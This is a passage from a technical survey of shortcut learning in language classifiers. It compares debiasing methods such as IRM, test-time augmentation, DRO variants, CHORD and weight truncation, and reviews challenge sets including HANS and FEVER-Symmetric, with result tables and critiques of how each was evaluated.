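IRM made the classifier less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy on the original reviews by 4.3 points. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 10$, accuracy over all three versions was 74.5%, slightly above the 73.9% from ordinary training, but the names still had most of their effect.

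With the strong penalty, IRM reversed the effect of Adam Sandler's name on positive reviews, so adding it raised accuracy by 5.1 points. Adding Morgan Freeman's name to negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. These changes partly cancel when averaged, so the average understates how much the classifier depends on the names.

### Editing the text at test time

All the methods so far change how the classifier learns. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) presents CTTA, which leaves the trained model unchanged and changes the texts it classifies. For each test text, an editor writes one version for every possible value of the shortcut, such as the same biography about a man and about a woman. The language model classifies all the versions, and CTTA averages the predicted probabilities.

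The average works because, under certain conditions, the shortcut shifts every prediction by the same amount. Let $f^*(x)$ be the probability of label 1 given only the relevant content of text $x$, and let $p_s(x)$ be the model's probability for the version with shortcut value $s$. If content and shortcut are independent once the label is known, the edits are perfect and the model has learned the training distribution exactly, then

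$$\ln\frac{p_s(x)}{1-p_s(x)} = \ln\frac{f^*(x)}{1-f^*(x)} + \ln\frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)} .$$

Suppose the content of a film review gives an 80% probability that it is positive, and the marker occurs in 95% of negative and 5% of positive reviews. The last term is then $\pm\ln 19 = \pm 2.94$. The model gives "positive" a probability of 98.7% without the marker and 17.4% with it. The plain average of the two is 58.0%, whichever version the user submitted. This average still favors the right label, but it is well below the 80% that the content justifies.

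The best weight for each version is the probability of that shortcut value given the content. For this review, the weight is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$ for the version without the marker, and the weighted average is $0.77 \times 98.7 + 0.23 \times 17.4 = 80\%$, which is the correct value. These weights are not directly available from the model, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to each edited text. The estimates can be wrong, so their Select-CTTA method runs three checks on unlabelled test data and uses equal weights if any check fails. It checks that the shortcut affects predictions, that the weights do not nearly always favor the same version, and that they rise and fall with the evidence in the content.

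Under the conditions above, equal weights are guaranteed to rank the texts in the same order as $f^*$, from least to most likely to have label 1, so they give the best AUROC that any method ignoring the shortcut can reach. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random example with label 1 higher than a random example with label 0. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The experiments used six open language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, on two tasks:

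- In the math task, the model judges whether a solution is correct. The shortcut is a final sentence in which the user calls the solution correct or incorrect, or is unsure. In training, "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones.
- In the occupation task, the model decides whether a biography from Bias in Bios is about an attorney or a paralegal. In training, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men.

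Matton and colleagues swapped these percentages in the test data. They fine-tuned the models either on all the text or only on the label, and also tested them without fine-tuning. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on data in which the shortcut did not predict the label. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Task | Fine-tuning | AUROC: unedited | AUROC: Select-CTTA | AUROC: balanced training | Accuracy: unedited | Accuracy: Select-CTTA | Accuracy: balanced training |
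|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | All text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 5.9% | 59.7% | 57.1% |
| Math | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 6.4% | 52.1% | 71.5% |
| Math | None | 0.113 | 0.609 | | 27.8% | 56.5% | |
| Occupation | All text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 29.2% | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| Occupation | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 38.6% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| Occupation | None | 0.762 | 0.792 | | 66.9% | 69.2% | |

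On the occupation task, editing at test time did about as well as balanced training. On the math task, it removed the influence of the user's opinion, but accuracy stayed between 52% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced training on the label alone reached 71.5%, so the models were able to learn more about the task than they did from data where they could rely on the shortcut. Editing can't supply what they didn't learn. When Matton and colleagues weakened the shortcut from 95% to 75% in this setting, Select-CTTA's AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.796, about the same as with balanced training.

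The models followed the user's opinion on the math task even without fine-tuning, so that shortcut was already present before anyone planted it.

The other test-time methods were less reliable. Batch calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for one label, left AUROC unchanged because it doesn't alter the ranking of examples. A version of contextual calibration with a separate correction for each shortcut value reached 0.890 to 0.933 on the occupation task after fine-tuning, but only 0.111 to 0.430 on math. Without fine-tuning, its AUROC on occupation was higher than Select-CTTA's (0.806 against 0.792), but its probabilities were less accurate. Out-of-context prompting, in which the model rewrites the text with random shortcut values, scored 0.552 on math and 0.777 on occupation.

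Like IRM, Select-CTTA lowers performance when the shortcut still holds. On test data with the same percentages as the training data, the unedited models fine-tuned on the label alone had an AUROC of 0.964 on math and 0.992 on occupation. With Select-CTTA, these fell to 0.676 and 0.945.

### Strengths and limits of planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut lets researchers control it in ways that real data don't allow. They can make it stronger or weaker, reverse it without changing the content, and compare the result with training on balanced data. These experiments showed that IRM's gain depends on label noise and that a strong shortcut can keep a model from learning the task. In the experiments with actor names, researchers can also compare predictions on the same review, so a difference in difficulty between groups can't explain the result.

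But this control depends on knowing the shortcut, and a developer who knew it could often fix the problem more easily. Deleting "so ," from the start of every sentence would completely remove the shortcut in BiasedSST without a debiasing method. Neutral CTTA does almost the same on the math task by removing the user's opinion before the model answers. BiasedSST is a useful test of methods such as RP-DRO only because they are not told what the shortcut is. Shortcuts in ordinary text can be spread over style, vocabulary and sentence structure, as Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge, so there may be no single word to delete.

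Planted shortcuts are also unusually easy to learn. A fixed word in a fixed position that predicts the correct label 95% of the time favors methods such as JTT and Learning from Failure, which assume that a model learns the shortcut before the task. It also favors RP-DRO, because the adversary only has to recognize one word together with a label. The gap between RP-DRO and KL DRO could be smaller on subtler shortcuts.

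IRM had a different advantage, because Grunenwald and colleagues built environments in which the shortcut varied in strength. Natural sources may not differ in this way, and they cite earlier work that found little benefit from IRM when the environments were text genres. They did not compare IRM with Group DRO, JTT or other debiasing methods, so its gains over ordinary training do not show that it is the best choice. They also kept the encoder frozen, while most developers fine-tune all of it.

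Using the same dataset with a planted shortcut to both design and test a method can make the results too favorable. Michel and colleagues used BiasedSST to check the limit on adversaries in P-DRO's stopping rule. In a later paper, they chose to count errors instead of averaging the loss because this worked better in preliminary tests on BiasedSST. They then evaluated both methods on the same dataset.

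Even the biographies used to test CTTA are partly artificial. The test set has 291 paralegals, only 48 of whom were men in the original data, but the reversed version needs 276 men. Matton and colleagues made up the difference by having a language model change the gender in other paralegals' biographies. They did the same to get enough female attorneys, so at least 456 of the 582 test biographies had already been rewritten. CTTA then used the same editing procedure to change the gender back. Texts that have been edited this way once may be easier to change again, so CTTA could do worse on unedited biographies.

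## Real datasets with annotated groups

In real text, researchers choose an attribute that they suspect acts as a shortcut, such as the mention of a religion, and annotate it to form the groups. They cannot set the shortcut's strength or simply delete it to see what changes. Test results depend on which attribute they choose, how accurately they annotate it and how finely they divide the data.

### How researchers form the groups

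| Dataset | Labels | Annotated attribute | Groups | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Toxic, non-toxic | Mention of each of eight identities | 16, overlapping | Comments that mention none of the eight |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | Negation word in the hypothesis | 6 | All other shortcuts, such as shared words |
| DWMW17 | Hate speech, offensive, neither | Dialect, guessed by a classifier | 12 | Separate results for small groups |
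| FDCL18 | Hateful, abusive, normal, spam | Dialect, guessed by a classifier | 16 | Separate results for small groups |

The eight identities in CivilComments are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Each identity defines two groups, the toxic comments that mention it and the non-toxic ones. Groups can overlap, so a toxic comment about Black Christians belongs to one group for Black and one for Christian. A comment that mentions none of the eight, such as one that mentions only a disability or a nationality, counts toward average accuracy but not worst-group accuracy.

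The MultiNLI groups record only whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. A classifier that relies on how many words the two sentences share could still do well in all six groups.

The tweet datasets DWMW17 and FDCL18 are named for their creators' initials and the years 2017 and 2018. DWMW17 has about 25,000 tweets, of which 6% are hate speech, 76% offensive and 18% neither. FDCL18 has about 100,000 tweets, of which 5% are hateful, 27% abusive, 54% normal and 14% spam. Earlier work had found that toxic labels in such data correlate with markers of minority dialects, and that classifiers amplify the correlation. The datasets don't include dialect labels, so Michel and colleagues used an existing classifier to sort the tweets into White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other English.

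The guessed dialects correlate strongly with users' self-reported race, but wrong guesses shrink the measured differences between groups. Suppose a toxicity classifier is right on 50% of the African American English tweets with some label and on 80% of the other tweets with that label. If a fifth of the tweets in the "African American" group belong elsewhere, the group's measured accuracy is $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 80 = 56\%$.

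Some groups have very few test tweets, so Michel and colleagues merge all groups with fewer than 100 into one before measuring worst-group accuracy. This reduces sampling error, although accuracy measured on 100 tweets still has a standard error of up to 5 points. Merging can also hide a group with low accuracy. If three groups of 40 tweets had accuracies of 10%, 50% and 60%, the merged group's accuracy would be 40%.

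Low worst-group accuracy on these tweets may also be due to class imbalance rather than dialect. Only 5% of the tweets in FDCL18 are hateful, so a classifier that seldom predicts "hateful" will do badly on hateful tweets in every dialect.

### P-DRO and RP-DRO on tweets

Michel and colleagues tested P-DRO on both tweet datasets and RP-DRO on FDCL18. They used BERT as the classifier for FDCL18. For DWMW17, they used the small BiLSTM from the BiasedSST experiments. The next table gives means over five runs on FDCL18, with standard deviations for worst-group accuracy. "Validation groups" means that they used group labels on the validation data to choose the stopping point and hyperparameters. Group DRO also used group labels in training.

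| Method on FDCL18 | Worst group, no group labels | Average, no group labels | Worst group, validation groups | Average, validation groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.57% ± 7.00 | 81.56% | 34.07% ± 3.20 | 78.78% |
| Topic DRO | 16.48% ± 5.46 | 80.49% | 34.82% ± 3.73 | 79.59% |
| χ² DRO | 15.70% ± 2.56 | 81.55% | | |
| CVaR DRO | 11.19% ± 7.64 | 69.19% | | |
| KL DRO | 17.54% ± 6.41 | 81.20% | 43.13% ± 6.97 | 69.51% |
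| P-DRO | 30.25% ± 10.13 | 79.91% | 47.61% ± 4.53 | 74.82% |
| RP-DRO | 53.52% ± 1.66 | 76.62% | | |
| Group DRO (oracle) | | | 55.23% ± 3.97 | 72.43% |

RP-DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 34 points over ordinary training and lowers average accuracy by 5. Its worst-group accuracy is within 1.7 points of Group DRO's, a gap smaller than the standard error across runs, and its average accuracy is 4 points higher. This result is stronger evidence than the one on BiasedSST, because Michel and colleagues had used BiasedSST to decide how RP-DRO should select a model.

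KL DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 2% to 28% on BiasedSST, but on FDCL18 it did no better than ordinary training. This may be because it is sensitive to wrong labels, which are plausible in FDCL18 because annotators had to separate hateful tweets from merely abusive ones. But Michel and colleagues tested this explanation only on BiasedSST.

Model selection also explains part of KL DRO's poor result. Its worst-group accuracy rises from 17.5% to 43.1% when group labels in the validation set are used to select the model, so some training runs produced more robust classifiers that were not selected without group labels. Ordinary training gains 14.5 points from the same change, about 40% of the gap between ordinary training without group labels and Group DRO.

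A small number of group labels may be enough for this purpose. In tests on bird photographs, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* used group labels for a tenth of the minority validation examples. This raised JTT's worst-group accuracy from 62.7% to 84.4%, close to the 86.6% it reached with all the labels.

On DWMW17, validation groups raised the worst-group accuracy of Topic DRO by about 7 points but did not help any other method.

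| Method on DWMW17 | Worst group, no group labels | Average, no group labels | Worst group, validation groups | Average, validation groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.19% ± 1.70 | 69.44% | 53.15% ± 0.87 | 69.64% |
| Topic DRO | 45.26% ± 3.47 | 61.68% | 52.02% ± 1.26 | 69.11% |
| KL DRO | 54.13% ± 1.14 | 70.54% | 49.41% ± 5.60 | 58.53% |
| P-DRO | 69.06% ± 1.70 | 69.69% | 63.05% ± 4.25 | 63.07% |
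| Group DRO (oracle) | | | 74.50% ± 1.74 | 65.79% |

P-DRO gains 16 points in worst-group accuracy without group labels, and its average accuracy does not fall. With validation groups it does 6 points worse, a difference of about three standard errors. This may be because the lowest accuracy among several small validation groups is a noisy basis for choosing a model.

The averages on DWMW17 are hard to interpret. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is higher than its average, which is impossible if both cover the same tweets and the average weights groups by their size. Ordinary training's average is also below 76%, the accuracy of a classifier that labels every tweet offensive. Either the average uses a different weighting or the table contains an error, so it is unclear how much P-DRO lowers overall accuracy on this dataset.

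### The same comments in 72 groups and in four

How well a method appears to work on CivilComments depends heavily on how the groups are defined. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* evaluated the same methods on the usual 16 groups and on a finer division into 72. The finer division adds all 28 pairs of the eight identities, each crossed with the two labels, for 56 more groups, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians.

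The comparison includes two versions of BR-DRO, the paper's own method. One limits the information that the model assigning the weights can use about each text (the bottleneck), and the other penalizes large parameters in that model. "Label balancing" corrects for the rarity of toxic comments but does not account for identities.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst of 16 groups | Worst of 72 groups | Change |
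|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.3% | 57.2% | 52.8% | −4.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 92.4% | 58.9% | 51.7% | −7.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 92.3% | 60.2% | 56.5% | −3.7 |
| Label balancing | 91.7% | 67.7% | 61.9% | −5.8 |
| JTT | 90.8% | 69.4% | 60.5% | −8.9 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 90.5% | 68.7% | 62.9% | −5.8 |
| BR-DRO, penalty | 91.0% | 68.9% | 62.5% | −6.4 |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 70.0% | 63.0% | −7.0 |

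Every worst-group accuracy had to fall or stay the same, because the 72 groups include the original 16. The new groups are also smaller, so sampling error lowers the minimum further. The drop varies by method. JTT loses the most and falls from second place to fifth, while Learning from Failure goes from slightly ahead of ordinary training to slightly behind it. The standard errors are between 0.5 and 1.1 points, so many of these changes in rank could be chance. The large differences persist, and Group DRO beats ordinary training by 12.8 points on 16 groups and by 10.2 on 72.

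Label balancing alone achieves 10.5 of those 12.8 points, and 9.1 of the 10.2. So most of the apparent protection against identity shortcuts on this dataset comes from correcting for the small number of toxic comments.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, divided comments much more coarsely. They crossed the toxicity label with a single attribute, whether a comment mentions Black people, to get four non-overlapping groups. Their classifier was DistilBERT.

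The experiment has two versions. In one, the methods are given the four groups. In the other, they are given only two environments that each mix all four groups. Each environment contains half of every common group, but one has a third of every rare group and the other has two thirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy for different shares of wrong training labels.

| Method | Known groups: 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | Two environments: 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 25% wrong |
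|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.8% | 67.9% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| IRM | 89.2% | 66.9% | 54.2% | 60.3% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.9% | 69.7% | 55.4% | 73.3% | 60.2% | 52.2% |

The 89.8% for ERM is not comparable with the 57.2% for ordinary training on 16 groups. ERM here gives every known group or environment equal weight, so with four known groups it amounts to reweighting. With two environments it is closer to ordinary training, and its accuracy on the same four groups is 69.2%, which is 20.6 points lower. Using four groups rather than 16 may explain some of the remaining 12-point difference, but the network and the tuning also differ.

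With known groups, Group DRO leads ERM by only 2.1 points. Results on this version of CivilComments could suggest that equal group weights nearly solve the problem, but with the 72 groups, worst-group accuracy is 63% even for Group DRO.

### Wrong labels in real and synthetic data

Qiao and Low explain why wrong labels push a classifier toward a shortcut by counting the examples it has to memorize. Suppose the content of a text would always give the correct label, the shortcut agrees with the correct label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ training examples, and a share $\eta$ of the training labels is wrong. A content classifier then has to memorize the $n\eta$ wrong labels. A shortcut classifier has to memorize every example where the shortcut disagrees with the recorded label, which is $n(1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta)$ examples. The difference is

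$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

For 1,000 film reviews with a marker that indicates the correct label 95% of the time, the shortcut classifier must memorize 50 more reviews than the content classifier if all labels are correct. The difference falls to 40 reviews when 10% of the labels are wrong and to 25 when 25% are wrong. Memorizing requires larger parameters, and gradient descent tends to find solutions with small ones, so the content classifier's advantage shrinks as the share of wrong labels grows. The proof covers linear classifiers with more features than training examples and assumes that using the shortcut takes smaller parameters than using the content.

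IRM's penalty discourages very confident predictions, which makes it harder to memorize wrong labels. On digit images with a planted colour shortcut and 25% wrong labels, IRM reached 73.2% accuracy and ERM 39.5%. On CivilComments, IRM does worse than ERM in all six settings in the table.

Qiao and Low suggest that real shortcuts may be harder to learn than a planted colour, and that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorize less. The environments may also have varied too little for IRM. In the two image datasets they divided the same way as CivilComments, the strength of the shortcut differed by less than 2 percentage points between environments, compared with 10 in the digit data.

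### Annotated attributes and the shortcuts a model uses

All these tests assume that the classifier relies on the annotated attribute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, object that it may not, because the features a network prefers depend on its architecture and even on its random starting values. Removing an annotated attribute may therefore leave the network's actual shortcut in place. They also cite evidence that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. The UNMASK results are consistent with the first objection, since neither encoder relied on one of the strongest correlations in MultiNLI.

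Their alternative is to infer the groups from the trained classifier, with a method called CHORD. It starts from the idea that a shortcut may be hard to separate from other features in one network but easier in another. It therefore represents each text with several networks, including the classifier's own encoder and other pretrained encoders such as RoBERTa. Each representation is called a view. CHORD then works as follows:

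1. In each view, compute the mean vector $\mu_k$ of the texts with each label $k$. For a text with vector $z_i$ and label $y_i$, compute $d_i = \lVert z_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2 - \min_{u \ne y_i} \lVert z_i - \mu_u \rVert^2$. If $d_i$ is positive, the text is closer to another label's mean and counts as an outlier.
2. Return to the classifier's own features. For each view's division into outliers and other texts, rescale the features so that both parts of each class move toward the midpoint between them.
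3. Keep the outliers that are now closest to the mean of their own label. These are the likely minority examples.
4. Retrain only the last layer, taking half of each batch from these examples and half from texts that were not outliers.

In the film reviews, a positive review with the marker might lie closer to the mean of the negative reviews than to the mean of the positive ones. If reducing the features associated with the marker moves it back among the positive reviews, CHORD treats it as a minority example. If it stays closer to the negative mean, it may be mislabelled or hard to classify, and CHORD leaves it out.

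Li and colleagues use no group labels for training or model selection. They compare CHORD with other recent methods that infer a model's biases, including Evidential Alignment, which uses the model's uncertainty, and ShortcutProbe, which searches the model's internal features for shortcuts. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
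| Ordinary training | None | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| JTT | Validation | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | None | 74.3% | 79.9% |
| Evidential Alignment | None | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| CHORD | None | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| DFR | Validation | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On MultiNLI, CHORD gains 7.1 points over ordinary training and comes within 2.5 points of Group DRO. A version that uses only the classifier's own features gains five points, so the additional views contribute about two. The reported standard deviation of 0.1 points comes from retraining the last layer ten times on one fixed encoder. It doesn't include the variation from fine-tuning the encoder again, which may be larger.

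The CivilComments results warrant more caution. The three methods that infer biases without group labels score around 80%, while Group DRO and DFR, which use group labels, score around 70%. The methods do not split this way on MultiNLI. Li and colleagues state that all methods use the same group definitions, but for each competing method they took the better of the published result and their own reproduction. If some of the published results used fewer or coarser groups, that alone could produce a difference of this size.

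A speech experiment addresses the objection more directly. Li and colleagues trained one CHORD model to recognize emotions in recordings of actors and evaluated it with five groupings, based on sex, race, two ways of dividing speakers by age, and sex combined with race. CHORD had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training under all five groupings, averaging 67.0% compared with 59.6% for ordinary training. Group DRO averaged 59.2%, even when each model was trained on the same groups used to test it. The comparison may be unfair to Group DRO, since they trained one Group DRO model per attribute and did not tune the method.

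Methods that infer groups still need annotated groups for evaluation in these experiments. CHORD's 75.3% on MultiNLI shows that it reduces negation-related errors without negation labels. That result leaves open whether CHORD also removes shortcuts that nobody has annotated, which was the original objection.

### Removing part of the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, try to remove shortcuts after fine-tuning, by changing the weights directly. They tested three language models with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Gemma families. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and write the difference as a sum of simple parts, a singular value decomposition:

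$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r \ge 0.$$

Each part responds to inputs in the direction $v_i$ by changing the output in the direction $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of the change. Sun and Troitskii keep the $k$ largest parts, drop the rest and add the result back to the original weights:

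$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top .$$

They applied this to CivilComments, MultiNLI, a dataset of question pairs that may be paraphrases (QQP) and a fact-checking dataset (FEVER). On MultiNLI, they studied the number of shared words as the shortcut instead of negation, so their results there cover different groups from the earlier tests.

They measured the gap as accuracy on majority examples minus accuracy on minority examples. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found a setting that narrowed this gap while lowering overall accuracy by less than 2 points. The reductions ranged from 23% for the Gemma model on MultiNLI to 68% for the smallest Qwen model on CivilComments. The abstract describes a reduction of up to five times, but a 68% reduction is about threefold. The best settings kept only 5% to 20% of the singular directions.

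A narrower gap is not the same as higher worst-group accuracy, since it can also come from doing worse on the majority. If majority and minority examples count equally, with overall accuracy $A$ and gap $\Delta$, then

$$A_{\text{minority}} = A - \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

Suppose truncation lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 78% and halves the gap from 20 to 10 points. Minority accuracy then rises from 70% to 73%, and majority accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. If the gap instead started at 6 points and fell to 3, minority accuracy would drop from 77% to 76.5%.

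Sun and Troitskii describe the method as free of group labels. The truncation itself needs none, but they chose how many directions to keep by measuring the gap, which requires knowing which examples belong to the minority. They also chose the best setting by its score on the evaluation data, which makes the reported reductions somewhat too favorable.

Which parts of the update are kept seems to matter. On CivilComments, keeping the smallest parts instead of the largest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping random parts gave intermediate results. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that limits the update to a small number of directions from the start of training, did not narrow the gap as much at the same accuracy. The advantage over LoRA held for all three models but was smaller for the larger ones.

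Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning stores broadly useful patterns in the largest parts of the update and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the smaller parts. To test the limits of this idea, they added a fixed marker string to every negative film review in the training data and to no positive ones. The marker therefore predicted the label 100% of the time, compared with 95% for the marker in BiasedSST. In the test data, half the reviews with each label had the marker.

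The fine-tuned model scored 51% on this test. It was right on about nine in ten reviews where the marker matched the label and one in ten where it didn't, a gap of 83 points. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 88% with almost no gap. As Sun and Troitskii removed more of the update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank, reaching 87% and 4 points when they kept 5% of the directions. Truncation had nearly restored the original model rather than separating the task from the shortcut.

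They attribute this to the marker being the only thing that fine-tuning could learn. The reviews still contained opinions, but the marker made them unnecessary for predicting the training labels. On the four other datasets, accuracy stayed nearly constant while the gap narrowed, as expected if the smaller parts contain more of the shortcut. But a partial return to the original model could also narrow the gap, and Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't say how much each effect contributes. Keeping only 5% to 20% of the singular directions discards much of what fine-tuning changed, because 90% of the update's squared size is spread over 73% to 78% of them.

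## Challenge sets built to defeat a known shortcut

Tests on annotated groups depend on the minority examples in a dataset, and there may be very few. In the MultiNLI training data, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but only 261 such pairs with another label. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a classifier could label them correctly by using a second shortcut. A challenge set makes up for this shortage with new examples.

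### How the sets are built

HANS tests three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before. In all three pairs below, the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Shortcut: predict entailment if the hypothesis... | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
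| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so a classifier can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd.

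*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies a similar idea to paraphrases. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but different meanings. Zhang and colleagues created 108,463 pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and human raters judged the results. Models trained on existing datasets scored below 40% on these pairs. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised this to 85%.

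FEVER-Symmetric tests fact verification, in which a classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. The original dataset, FEVER, has a shortcut in the wording of its claims. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of training claims containing "did not" had the label "refutes". A BERT model that saw only the claim was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three labels. To remove this shortcut, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each original pair, then matched each claim with each piece of evidence to make four pairs.

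| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supports | Refutes |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refutes | Supports |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a classifier that uses only the claim gets exactly half the pairs right. But some of the new sentences are factually false, as in this example, so a classifier may also fail because it relies on what it learned in pretraining instead of the evidence.

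*Adversarial NLI* (2019), or ANLI, collected inference examples over three rounds. People wrote examples meant to fool a model, and a new model was trained after each round. This process did not start from a named shortcut, so the examples can expose weaknesses that nobody had listed, but a wrong answer does not reveal which shortcut caused it.

### What a HANS score near 50% means

Half the pairs in HANS are entailments. If a classifier gets a share $E$ of these right and a share $N$ of the other pairs, then

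$$\text{HANS accuracy} = \frac{E + N}{2}.$$

A classifier that always predicts entailment has $E = 100\%$ and $N = 0\%$, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The BERT model of McCoy and colleagues came close to this. It was right on 95% to 99% of the entailment pairs for each shortcut, but on only 16% of the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent. Its overall accuracy was about 55%.

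In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, BERT with ordinary training scored 52.4% on HANS, about what guessing would give. But it correctly classified only 5.4% of non-entailment pairs on average, with 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds.

Difficult sentences alone can't explain this pattern. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI and were right on 76% of the pairs they judged, but their accuracy was nearly the same for entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

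Most pairs in the part of PAWS used with a dataset of Quora questions are not paraphrases, so a classifier could score well by rejecting most pairs. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) therefore reports accuracy on paraphrases and non-paraphrases separately.

### Early results with reweighting and product of experts

Schuster and colleagues tried to remove the claim shortcut from FEVER by reweighting the training examples. They gave example $i$ a weight of $1 + \alpha_i$ and measured how strongly each phrase $j$ in the claims pointed to label $c$:

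$$b_j^c = \frac{\text{total weight of examples with phrase } j \text{ and label } c}{\text{total weight of examples with phrase } j}.$$

They then chose the $\alpha_i$ to minimize $\sum_j \max_c b_j^c + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$, where the second term discourages large weights. In the reweighted data, claims labeled "refutes" made up only 35% of the total weight of claims containing "did not", close to the one third that an even split among three labels would give.

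*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) applied product of experts with a bias model given only the shortcut. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) did not specify the shortcut and instead used TinyBERT as the bias model, a network so small that it was expected to learn mainly shortcuts.

| Experiment | Method | Ordinary FEVER data | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
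| Schuster and colleagues | Ordinary training | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| Schuster and colleagues | Reweighting | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* | Ordinary training | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* | PoE | 84.5% | 66.3% |
| *Learning from others' mistakes* | Ordinary training | 85.6% | 55.1% |
| *Learning from others' mistakes* | PoE with a small bias model | 82.0% | 60.0% |
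| *Learning from others' mistakes* | The same plus the ordinary loss | 85.3% | 57.9% |

Every method gained accuracy on the challenge set and lost some on ordinary data. PoE gained most when its designers knew the shortcut, 9.8 points compared with 4.8 for the version with a small bias model. The 3.3-point gain from reweighting is less certain because the full challenge set has only 956 pairs. An accuracy near 60% therefore has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, so part of the gain could be chance.

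### Variation between training runs

A single training run can give a misleading result on a challenge set. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
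| HANS, non-entailment with lexical overlap | 5% | 55% |
| Of these, pairs with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |

A run's MultiNLI score is almost no help in predicting whether it will do well on HANS. MultiNLI contains so few counterexamples to the shortcut that a network can fit the data about equally well with or without using it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later evidence that the better and worse runs lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The runs therefore seem to have found different solutions, so their average may not describe any one of them well.

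Comparisons often use only three runs, and averages over so few runs can be imprecise. For one of the product-of-experts (PoE) variants that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, accuracy on non-entailment pairs with lexical overlap had a standard deviation of 18.5 points between runs. A three-run average therefore has a standard error of 10.7 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 86 runs. The overall HANS score varies less because half of it comes from entailment pairs, which the model nearly always classifies correctly.

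### When a debiased classifier switches shortcuts

A better score on a challenge set shows that a classifier relies less on one shortcut, but the classifier could be relying on another shortcut instead of the intended features. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested this by planting two independent shortcuts in the same data and debiasing against only one.

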